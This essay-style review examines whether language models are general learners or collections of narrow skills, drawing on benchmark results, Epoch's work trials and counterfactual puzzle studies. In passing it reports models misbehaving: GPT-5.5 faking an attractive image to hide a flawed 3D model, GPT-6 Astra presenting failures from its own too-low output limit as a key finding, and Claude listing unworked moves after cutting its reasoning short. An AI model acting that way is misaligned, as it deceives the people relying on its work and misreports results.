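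To test what size contributes, the developer could repeat the same plan with networks of several sizes and identical data, then count how many examples each needs to learn a newly invented task. If larger networks only store more, they should need as many examples as smaller ones.

Some of the training experiments described earlier partly follow this design, because the researchers trained copies of one model on a single subject each. In *Breaking Barriers*, the benefits of training spread between mathematics and programming but not to fields such as law. At least in that small model, the skills were partly connected but did not all depend on one general ability.

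## Success on valued work and the argument from narrow competence

Correlations show only how models differ from one another. The most persuasive argument that language models are general is based on what the leading models have achieved, and they achieved a great deal in 2026.

### The case from achievement

In their *Nature* article, Chen and colleagues looked for breadth and depth. By breadth, Johnson explains, they meant ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. By depth they meant strong performance within each. In outline, their argument runs:

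1. We judge that other people have general intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates until general intelligence is the best explanation of it.
3. Leading language models now supply as much evidence of this kind as people do, or more.
4. So by the same standard, they have general intelligence too.

They also reply to many other objections. They compare the way models make things up to false memories, which people have while still thinking well. In response to the objection that models have no bodies, they point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They note that the Oracle of Delphi, like a model, acted only when someone asked it to. Some critics object that models have no internal model of the world, and they answer that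 this requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous found some of these replies hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, then calls it biased to expect abilities that involve a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the article slips from discussing general intelligence to using the term AGI.

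For the question of general learning, Chen and colleagues' most important reply is to critics who say that children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need vast numbers of them. The reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. The two do play equally well, but the nine-year difference would be our best clue to which of them would learn bridge faster. So even if Chen and colleagues are right that models are intelligent, their conclusion is about what models can do, not how well they learn.

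Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, attacked the inference from performance to intelligence. He argued that a large enough lookup table could in principle carry on any typed conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He also argued that a thing's origin affects what we can infer from its appearance. A glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree, but it would be much weaker evidence if you knew that people had worked hard to make imitation fruit and that some might be on the shelf.

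The lookup table shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't help much in judging real models, because a table that size might not fit in the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this and says it doesn't affect the conceptual point. The fruit example is more useful because developers have worked very hard to make models succeed at the tasks we would use to judge them, which makes success more likely even for a system without general ability.

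### What models achieved in 2026

The *Nature* article, published in February, said that models had not yet reached its highest tier, which requires revolutionary discoveries. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

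GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* notes that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. In biology, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable, found a new way to predict the structure of whole capsids, the protein shells that can deliver gene therapies. It accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted.

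In software, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has its own kernel, windows, a login screen, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably belongs in the highest tier. Anyone who found the argument from achievement convincing in February should find it more convincing now.

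### Why success at valued tasks is weak evidence

The argument on the other side accepts all of these achievements.

1. Tasks that people value attract training data, graded practice and selection among models.
2. With enough of these, a system can succeed at a task without being a general learner.
3. So a system with only narrow competences would probably succeed at many valued tasks too.
4. So success at valued tasks does little to show which kind of system a model is.

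Plenty of evidence supports the first premise, such as the simulated websites that developers build to train models to use a browser. Tests also favour commercially valuable work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. This is sensible for tracking AI's commercial effects, but a high score wouldn't show how a model would do in a field that nobody thought worth including.

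The usual examples for the second premise are programs such as Deep Blue, which needed no general ability to win at chess. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add an example from psychology in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their published reply to the *Nature* article. In 1964, Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

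Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the *Nature* article repeats the mistake of behaviourist psychologists, who treated behaviour as decisive and ignored what produces it. They cite an experiment in which language models and people rated how reliable news sources were. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer. This is good evidence that the models reached their ratings differently and would be less reliable in doubtful cases. It is weaker evidence about whether they are general learners, because a general learner could also work differently from a person or be overconfident.

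The Turing test is a clear example of a test that narrow methods can pass. In a study from March 2025, judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual people as human. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that Eugene Goostman, a far cruder chatbot, was once reported to have passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and the judges' gullibility. If a program that simple could do well, passing can't require much general ability.

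Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who debated with Abram Demski, gives the most careful version of the argument in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He describes a "broken inference". If a person talks well about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, we can safely assume that she understands the objects she describes well enough to recognise the same structure somewhere new, or to say what would happen if one of its properties changed. Benson-Tilsen argues that we can't assume this about a language model, because developers optimise models for tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples. Many tasks that reveal understanding in a person take a long time, are hard to score and have few recorded examples, so we rarely test models on them.

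He also thinks that when a language model does something surprising, we should raise our estimates of both how general it is and how much a system can do without being general. In his view, people who are impressed by language models usually revise only the first estimate.

For example, suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model is general and, separately, an 80% chance that writing a good legal brief requires generality. If it does, only a general model can write one. Suppose also that any model able to write a good brief succeeds 90% of the time. If the model then writes one, your probability that it is general should rise from 20% to 56%, and so should your probability that a system can write good briefs without being general. Someone who makes only the first change will treat the next good brief as stronger evidence of generality than it is.

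### A targeted task and an unannounced one

Success on a valued task can be much weaker evidence of generality than success on other tasks. Suppose a developer expects insurers to pay for a model that settles claims, and trains one on 100,000 graded claims. With that training, a general learner might reach a professional standard 95% of the time, and a narrow system 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, so if you initially thought the model was 50% likely to be general, its success would raise that probability only to 54%.

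Suppose a tester, without warning the developer, gives the same model a village's handwritten rules for sharing irrigation water and the records of three old disputes, then asks it to settle a new one. A general learner might succeed 60% of the time, since the rules are strange and the examples few, and a narrow system 5% of the time. Success is then 12 times as likely from a general learner, so it would raise the probability that the model is one from 50% to 92%. Few people would pay much for this ability, but success here is far better evidence of generality than success on valued work.

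A long list of valued tasks makes up for this less than one might expect. If ten tasks like the insurance claims gave independent evidence, the combined ratio would be about 5.6, enough to raise your confidence from 50% to 85%. But the successes aren't independent. If one thorough developer trained the model for all ten, a narrow system that succeeds at the first nine will almost certainly succeed at the tenth, so the tenth success adds almost no evidence.

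The narrow hypothesis implies that models should succeed mostly where training data is plentiful and answers can be graded reliably, and should do much worse elsewhere, even on tasks that people would pay for.

Results on freelance work fit the argument from narrow competence fairly well. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real projects, worth $144,000 in total, in areas such as architecture, animation and product design. Human evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects when the index began and 16.1% by July 2026. Newer models have since done better, but in July the generation of models that failed most of these projects was already writing excellent code.

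These projects are valuable but hard to grade automatically. When the organisers tried AI judges, the judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. On one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model in the right software. Without a reliable grader, developers can't easily set up the kind of practice that made models so good at mathematics. However, the projects require a model to operate complicated graphical programs, so some failures may come from clumsy use of software rather than an inability to learn the work.

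Other results fit the narrow hypothesis less well. Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, and Anthropic says this includes tasks it has never explicitly trained the model on. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and it beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. The model may still have been trained on related material, such as other simulations, since Anthropic rules out only explicit training. Even so, if the model had only a collection of separate skills, it shouldn't beat specialist systems at tasks outside that collection.

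Ethan Mollick gives another example in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked the model to turn a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colour of each key and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games, all on its first try. The task was new, but reading unfamiliar code is among the skills developers train most heavily. The result shows that this skill extends to strange devices, but not how well the model would do on an equally strange task with no code to read.

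### The induction from a growing list

Many people expect models to become fully general because the list of things they can do keeps growing. In his debate with Demski, Tsvi tried to spell out the reasoning:

1. AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks.
2. They may still do much worse at truly novel or creative tasks.
3. But if the trend continues, they will soon succeed at those too.

The conclusion follows only if the tasks being added are becoming more novel. People rarely state this assumption, and Tsvi asks what justifies it.

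His question is good because a list can grow steadily without any such change. Suppose a museum adds a language to its audio guide every month. After 40 months, you could confidently predict a 41st language, but you would have no reason to think the guide could handle a language nobody had recorded.

Demski first argued that GPT-2 wrote at about a middle-school level, GPT-3 at a high-school level and GPT-4 at an undergraduate level, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Tsvi replied that it would be no coincidence, because people wrote the training data. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument as first stated, but added that developers had already found ways past that limit. With reinforcement learning on graded problems, a model's ability no longer depends on how well people have done the task before.

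Events since the debate favour Demski, at least in mathematics. He and Tsvi had agreed that models did poorly at novel tasks. Demski gave the example of a model that could explain category theory like a textbook but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly new way. Its proofs of new theorems also usually contained a logical error, which became harder to spot with each new version. A computer has now checked a model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line. Someone who expected models to succeed at steadily more novel mathematical tasks made a risky prediction and was right.

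That doesn't justify the same prediction in every area. Demski's explanation depends on problems with answers that a program can grade, and mathematics has more of those than almost any other subject. There is no program like Lean to grade decisions about which question to study, or whether a friend needs advice or sympathy.

### Whether a proof of an open problem can be narrow

Quattrociocchi and colleagues discussed earlier cases in which models solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that these results mainly showed that models can search quickly through known techniques and recombine them. They added that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

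That answer was reasonable for the Erdős problems, but it doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, which leading mathematicians had tried to prove for over 150 years. The model also can't have remembered a proof, since none existed. So the result rules out the simplest version of the narrow view, in which a model only retrieves or lightly edits what people have already written.

The argument still holds in a more careful form, which is that a system can produce new things within a familiar kind of task and yet be unable to learn a new kind. AlphaGo played moves that astonished experts, but it couldn't have learned draughts from a rule book. Mathematics is also the subject best suited to targeted training, because a computer can check each step and give exact feedback millions of times. A narrow system is therefore more likely to make a great discovery in mathematics than in, say, history.

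However, mathematics is much less uniform than Go. Every game of Go has the same rules and board, whereas a mathematician working on a hard problem often has to define new objects, learn how they behave and borrow methods from a distant field. A model that does this while working on a proof is learning something, even if it works only on mathematics. If it can do this for primes, knots and differential equations, calling its competence narrow is misleading. It is still reasonable to doubt whether that competence extends beyond subjects where proof is possible.

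The proof's strength as evidence about the model also depends on how much Alpöge contributed. It is weaker evidence if he chose the approach and the model filled in the details than if he mostly supervised. The same applies to any joint achievement. Progress on a problem is also weaker evidence if a company selected that problem from a longer list because its model had made progress on it.

### Whether human experts would pass

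If success after a lot of targeted practice shows little about general learning, the same should be true of people. When a surgeon has performed 3,000 gall bladder operations, her success at the next one is poor evidence that she could learn to sail. We believe she could because she has picked up hundreds of other skills in passing, such as driving, cooking and using each new version of the hospital's software, and because we know a great deal about how other people learn.

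So the argument doesn't set a standard that people fail. It also explains why the same achievement can be stronger evidence in a person than in a model. Chen and colleagues write that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". We are right to do so because, as Greenblatt pointed out, people's time is limited. A woman who passed the bar exam, wrote an operating system and solved an open problem in physics would have to be a very fast learner, but a model that did all three would not.

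Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that tests designed for people rest on the assumption that the test-taker hasn't memorised thousands of books or a large part of the internet. When that assumption is false, a high score may not predict what it predicts for a person.

But sceptics ask too much if they require a model to succeed at once on a task unlike anything in its training, because people can't do that either. The surgeon will probably run aground the first afternoon she sails. She is a general learner because she will sail tolerably after a few weekends, so the fair comparison is how quickly a model improves at something new when someone points out its errors and it has a chance to practise.

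### When many skills amount to generality

If developers keep improving a model until it can do nearly everything people want done, someone might say it no longer matters whether the model is a general learner or a huge set of skills.

For some purposes, it wouldn't matter how a model acquired its skills. A company that needs its accounts done doesn't care how the model learned bookkeeping. Noema uses "general" in roughly this practical sense when it compares language models to ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1945. ENIAC could do almost any calculation, and was general in a way that earlier machines were not. But it did not learn, and people had to program it for each new kind of calculation.

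The difference between a model with many fixed skills and a general learner shows up when the tasks change. Suppose a model with fixed skills can do 99% of today's tasks, and each year 5% of tasks are replaced by new ones it can't do. After five years it could do about 77% of the tasks that exist then. A general learner would lose much less. Training the first model on the new tasks every year would keep it up to date, but then the training process would be the learner, not the finished model.

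Another test is whether a model can combine its skills. A model with 10,000 separate skills has about 50 million pairs of skills, and no developer can train every pair. If the model can handle most of the pairs people ask for, it must be combining skills itself. The small models described earlier were often bad at this, even when they had mastered both skills in a pair. If today's models are good at it, they have more than a collection of separate skills, and each skill they add lets them do many new tasks.

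So a system is a general learner when it can use its competences to acquire skills that nobody built into it, from a reasonable number of examples. Having many competences isn't enough, although it probably makes learning easier, because more of each new task will already be familiar.

Mitchell distinguishes tasks from jobs. Most jobs require a person to see how different tasks are related and to adapt when circumstances change. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later, Mitchell writes, AI has not replaced any radiologists, and there is a serious shortage of them. Regulation and cost probably explain part of this. But Hinton was thinking about one task, reading scans, and radiologists also do other things, such as deciding which scan to take and discussing an odd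 result with the surgeon.

### Epoch's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which developers have little reason to target. Anson Ho, a researcher there, started this in February 2026 by asking AI agents to do his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the approach of picking tasks that people really do at work and regularly checking how well AI does them. The agents failed all of his tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

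In October, as Mantell and Stewart reported, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic and drafting a short research article. Graders checked the results against a list of requirements based on the standards they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They warn that this doesn't mean the work is 65% automated, because the requirements that models met may have been the easy ones, and every result would have needed revision if an employee had handed it in.

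Models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

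*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on the November trial, which included newer models. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

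The argument from narrow competence predicts failures of this kind. The models did well on work with plentiful graded practice but badly on work that depends on taste and judgement. The crowded chart is especially strong evidence, because the model had the examples and still failed to learn what they had in common. The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also counts against the view that one general ability governs everything, since the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With so few tasks, though, part of the gap may be due to chance.

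No model met the standard, but this counts against them less than it seems to, because a single unmet requirement is enough to fail a task, and a clever new employee would probably fail many of these tasks in her first week too. Epoch also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing tasks that models can already do is reasonable in a study of what remains to be automated, but, as with GENERAL365, it makes the models look weaker.

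The rise from 65% for Fable 5.1 to 82% for Fable 5.2 may be the most informative result in the trial. Fable 5.2 came out two weeks after Epoch published the October results, so Anthropic is very unlikely to have trained it on them. If the two rounds are comparable, training on other things made the model better at Epoch's work, which would not happen if its skills were isolated from one another.

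### Uneven abilities

Mitchell thinks the unevenness of these results is a basic feature of language models. They do extremely well on some problems and fail, often unexpectedly, on similar ones. She argues that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in models. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

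This doesn't conflict with the strong correlations between benchmarks, because a weakness that every model shares has no effect on a correlation.

Mitchell attributes the unevenness to how models learn. People look for information, try things out in the world, have bodies and care what happens to them, while a model learns mainly by predicting text. She may be right, but if so, language models should be worst at physical tasks and stay bad at them. Fable 5.2's results with robots therefore count somewhat against her explanation.

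A simpler explanation is that models are uneven because they were trained more on some kinds of work than on others. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it had set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. These gaps are small, and companies with different priorities would produce them whether or not their models were general learners.

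Human abilities also look uneven if we don't use ourselves as the measure. Chen and colleagues note that an octopus can control its eight arms independently, which no person can do. So unevenness by itself is weak evidence against general learning. It is stronger evidence when a model fails at something very close to what it does well, because practice at one should have helped with the other.

The kind of unevenness has changed as well. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and he judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He calls it "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people on some important part of many tasks. But he says these gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. When he told it to launch a business that would make him $20,000 in a year, it screened 22 ideas, chose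 a newsletter for people who sell equipment to parks and water departments, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issue. It takes months to find out whether anyone will subscribe, and feedback that slow is scarce in training.

Mitchell also worries that even a high score doesn't show why a model's answers were right. She describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant lesions. The test photographs had the same pattern, so relying on rulers improved the network's score. A photograph of a harmless mole next to a ruler would have revealed this reliance.

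## Controlled variations on familiar problems

A controlled variation changes one feature of a test and keeps the rest, for example by placing a ruler next to a harmless mole in a photograph. To test language models this way, researchers take a problem that models usually solve, keep its logic, and change either a surface detail, such as a name or a number, or one of the rules. As with the disguised block puzzles described earlier, a solver that works from the logic should do about as well on the new version.

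Addition is a simple example. In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. Base 9 has no digit 9, so nine is written "10", and 27 + 62 = 100. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. In the left-hand column, 1 + 2 + 6 also makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again. Children learn the same method at school, except that they carry at ten.

### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave four models 11 tasks, each in its usual form and again with a changed rule. The table shows some of GPT-4's scores, in percent, when it was prompted to reason step by step.

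| Task | Changed rule | Usual form | Changed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Completing a set in a card game | Numbers must be mixed, not all the same or all different | 100 | 61 |
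| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 was barely better than chance once the pieces had moved.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the new rules. GPT-4 correctly gave the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases and the starting positions of the swapped chess pieces in every case, so its main difficulty was applying the rules.

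The scores also depended on how common each base is. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and GPT-4 got 60.2% of the base-8 sums and 74.0% of the base-16 sums right. It did much worse in base 9, even though base 9 is closer to base 10 than either of them. A general method for carrying should work about as well in base 9 as in base 8, so this is good evidence that GPT-4's skill depended on practice with particular bases.

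However, GPT-4 improved quickly when its prompt included worked examples. It got 79.7% of the base 9 sums right with four examples and 88.4% with 16. Wu and colleagues stress that this was still below its 99.9% in base 10. But a system that had merely memorised base 10 sums could hardly have gained 50 points from 16 examples. More likely, GPT-4 already had a fairly general method for addition and often failed to use it. Wu and colleagues also conclude that a model can reason and recite at the same time, and that some of the models' ability carries over to the changed tasks.

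Later studies found similar gaps. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) took small models trained with reinforcement learning and tested them on problems whose stated rules contradicted what the models had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model. The models tended to answer from memory instead of applying the stated rule.

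*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) objects that tasks like base 9 addition only require a model to follow a new rule. It also tests whether models can work backwards from what happened. Suppose Maya paid $11 for a notebook and four pens at $2 each. To calculate what she would have paid for the notebook and six pens, a solver must first find that the notebook cost $3. On school word problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to apply a change and 68.6% when it had to work backwards first. The extra step makes the problem harder for anyone, so the gap doesn't show how much the model relied on familiar problems.

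### Common answers and rare ones

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted where models would fail from how they are trained. A system that learns to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even if the task doesn't depend on likelihood. It should also do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones.

One test used a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

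The size of the shift also mattered. On the web, shifts of 13 places are over 100 times more common than shifts of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

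The comparison between shifts is better evidence of narrow competence than the comparison between likely and unlikely sentences. A person might also find a likely sentence easier to decode, because someone who has decoded "exactly plan" can guess the next three letters. But a person working through the alphabet would find a shift of 12 no harder than a shift of 13.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did nearly as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

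Some gaps also returned when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Equal scores near 100% can therefore hide a difference. Even when the scores were equal, the model sometimes wrote far more reasoning for the rare version. Training for reasoning had greatly reduced the effect that McCoy and colleagues predicted, but not removed it.

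### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people say "i j k m". In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on many analogy problems, including ones like this. They took this as evidence that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the model was relying on the familiar alphabet, so they shuffled it. Suppose the alphabet begins x, f, q, b, m. If "x f q" becomes "x f b", then "f q b" should become "f q m". Unlike Wu and colleagues, Lewis and Mitchell gave the same problems to people, who still did well, while the GPT models' scores fell sharply. So the drop can't be entirely because the problems were harder for everyone.

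Webb and his co-authors replied that the shuffled problems also test counting. To find the next letter, a solver has to track positions in an unfamiliar list, and models of the time were bad at that. When GPT-4 could write and run code to find the positions, it did about as well as people, so it seems to have understood the analogy but had trouble with the counting. People didn't need code, so the original drop still showed a real difference between them and the models, but it was weak evidence that the models couldn't reason by analogy.

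### Siblings and small kiwis

Alice has four brothers and one sister. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is two, because Alice is also his sister. In a 2024 paper, Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues reported that most leading models usually got such questions wrong. The models' accuracy also varied widely when the researchers changed only the numbers of brothers and sisters. That variation is stronger evidence of a reasoning failure than any one wrong answer, because a model that had worked out how the siblings are related should do equally well with any of these numbers.

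Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested something similar on a larger scale in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on these, although the strongest lost very little. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

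Mirzadeh and colleagues thought the models were matching patterns from their training instead of reasoning. That fits the kiwi error well, since school problems rarely mention a number the solver doesn't need. But children also learn to use every number they are given. When French researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was, many added the numbers and said 36. Those children could learn many new things, so using an irrelevant number is only moderate evidence against general learning.

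Models now have little trouble when only the quantities in a problem change, judging by GPT-4o's score of 93.1% on the easier problems in *Executable Counterfactuals*. But consistency is still a concern. In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer simple questions correctly across repeated attempts and slight variations (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). Even the best models still make mistakes on it.

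### Apple's growing puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), the most widely discussed study of this kind, kept the rules of four puzzles the same and changed only their size. It was published eight months after *GSM-Symbolic* and shares several authors with it.

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
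- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a line swap sides by sliding into the empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

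The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times at every size, mostly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, and let the models write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as or better than versions that reason at length before answering. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks but started to fail with eight.

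As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. In one case, Claude made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before its 50th move with twelve. It could also solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles.

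"The Illusion of Thinking" concludes that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain complexity. It also warns that its puzzles represent only a narrow part of reasoning.

### Unsolvable puzzles and very long answers

Within days, Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, the capacity Shojaee and colleagues said they used. Models therefore scored zero on puzzles that had no solution.

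Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the River Crossing puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only versions that have a solution. With a boat that holds four, the model reliably got 100 pairs across. It had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. So the failures on large River Crossing puzzles are not evidence against the models, but this result doesn't explain why Claude failed with three pairs.

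Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi required answers that were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks needs more than 300,000 tokens, far above the token limit. When he instead asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials. But eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse there. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggested that they cut their answers short. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

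The AI researcher Lawrence Chan saw something similar when he repeated the experiment. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, described the correct procedure, and then listed incorrect moves without working them out. This would explain why models wrote less reasoning for larger puzzles, and why giving them the procedure didn't help, since they could already describe it. It might also explain why Claude made its first error earlier in the list with twelve disks than with ten.

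Small errors can also produce a sudden collapse. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time and never notices a mistake. These are its chances of finishing without an error:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The model chooses moves equally well in every row. The apparent limit to its reasoning comes only from the length of the task.

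### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) therefore tested execution separately from reasoning. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word after another and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task needs no planning, but without written reasoning, even a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from near-perfect accuracy on the first word to below 50% within 15 turns.

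The models also made more mistakes in later turns when the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier ones. Reasoning before each answer removed this effect. OpenAI's GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, could do 432. People generally get better at a repetitive task with practice, so the effect is a weakness in models without written reasoning. But it concerns reliability more than the ability to find a method.

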